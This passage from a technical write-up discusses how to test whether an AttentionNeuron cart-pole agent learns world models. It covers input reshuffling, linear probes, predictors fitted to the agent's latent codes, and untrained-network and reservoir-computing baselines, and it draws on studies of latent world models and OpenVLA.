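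Reshuffling the inputs would make the test even stricter. If the cart's position moves from third place to second, an agent that still assumes the old order should at first predict about 0.28 for the third number, which is now the pole's angular velocity of about 2.0. An agent that represents only the state makes no prediction about places in the list, so the experimenter would need to test its predictions about the cart and pole instead.

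The closest measured analogue of a hidden input order is a hidden physical constant that stays fixed during an episode. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, stiffness and drag. They first trained a separate network to recover each constant from the raw observations, to estimate how much those observations reveal. They then trained world models and tested whether a linear probe could recover the constants from the models' internal states.

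The reference network recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.78. The R² was −0.01 for a world model that received touch readings but didn't have to predict them, and 0.50 when it also had to predict them. Stiffness became readable from the world model only when the training targets depended on it. By analogy, an agent trained only for reward might keep no more information about channel order than its actions require.

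Tan and colleagues also found that how well a probe can read a constant from a model doesn't show whether the model's forecasts use it correctly. In one model, a linear probe recovered drag with an R² of only 0.12 while objects were in contact with the finger, yet when objects glided freely, the glides it forecast shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. Drag was almost perfectly readable from another model during glides, but that model forecast longer glides when drag was higher, the opposite of what happens. For an agent with shuffled inputs, decoding the input order from its memory would likewise be a separate test from checking whether its forecasts depend on that order.

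### Fitting a predictor to an agent that has none

AttentionNeuron agents output only actions, so they have no rule f̂ to test, but an experimenter could fit one afterwards. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) does something similar with OpenVLA, a policy that controls a robot from images and instructions. The paper trains a probe to predict, from the policy's internal activations, how the policy's encoding of the scene will change over the next few steps. Decoding the current scene would have been trivial, since the policy receives it as input.

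For the cart-pole agent, the experimenter would freeze all the weights and record the 16-number latent code m_t and the push a_t at each step. They would then train a small network F to predict m_{t+1} from m_t and a_t. Applying F repeatedly on new episodes would give an LRC for the agent's codes.

The recordings would have to include random pushes. In normal play, the agent's push is a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the code, plus a constant, so the code already determines it. F could ignore the push and fit the data equally well, without capturing what a different push would do. Each channel's network takes the previous action as an input, so it would also need to receive the push actually made.

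The next code depends on the channels' memories as well as on the current code, so F could fit poorly even if the agent's memories contained everything needed for a good forecast. Comparing F with a version that also receives the memories would show how much the code leaves out.

As with the regression on the latent code, the most important baseline is a set of untrained layers that receive the same readings and pushes, with a new F fitted to each. Comparing the layers' LRCs would be unfair because some codes would be easier to predict than others. A fairer test would have each F forecast the same physical quantities, such as the pole's angle 20 steps ahead, and compare the errors. A forecast of no change would be a second baseline, and a network that receives the five readings in their usual order would show how accurate the forecasts can be.

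Untrained networks can do surprisingly well in such comparisons. Tan and colleagues used recordings from a real robot to test how well a probe could recover the force on the robot's wrist. For the current force, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 with an untrained network and 0.88 with the trained one. For the force 0.4 seconds ahead, it reached 0.38 with the untrained network and 0.47 with the trained one, while assuming the force would not change gave 0.31. Training therefore improved the R² for the future force by only 0.09, far less than the 0.47 alone would suggest.

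Reservoir computing gives a theoretical reason to expect this from networks with memory. In this method, a signal drives a fixed, usually random recurrent network, and only the output layer is trained. The output layer learns to reproduce the current signal, and the network can then forecast by taking its own output as input in place of the signal. *A KKL Observer Perspective on Reservoir Computing* (Bizyaeva, Castaños and Moreno, 2026) explains why this can work. If the effect of the network's starting state gradually fades, its internal state settles into a fixed relationship with the state of the system producing the signal. Adding an output layer that reconstructs the signal from this internal state then gives a working model of that system, even though the recurrent part is untrained. AttentionNeuron's channel memories are also recurrent networks, so their random versions may support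 good forecasts too.

The fitted F could also help measure the effect of a reshuffle. The experimenter would fit it on episodes with a fixed order, then apply it to episodes where the order changes partway through. The cart and pole don't jump when the inputs are reshuffled, so if the code depended only on their state, it would continue as predicted. If the channels' memories are misapplied, the code will depart from the prediction, and the number of steps until the two agree again would measure how long the disruption lasts. An untrained layer would probably be disrupted too, so the useful comparison is how quickly the trained and untrained layers recover.

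If F forecast much better from the trained codes than from the untrained ones, training must have made the codes more informative about the future. That would still not prove that the agent makes forecasts. The experimenter would have trained F on their own data, and F might have learned the dynamics itself from codes that merely describe the present well. Nothing in the cart-pole agent applies a rule like F to the code, and F could rely on differences in the code that don't affect the push.
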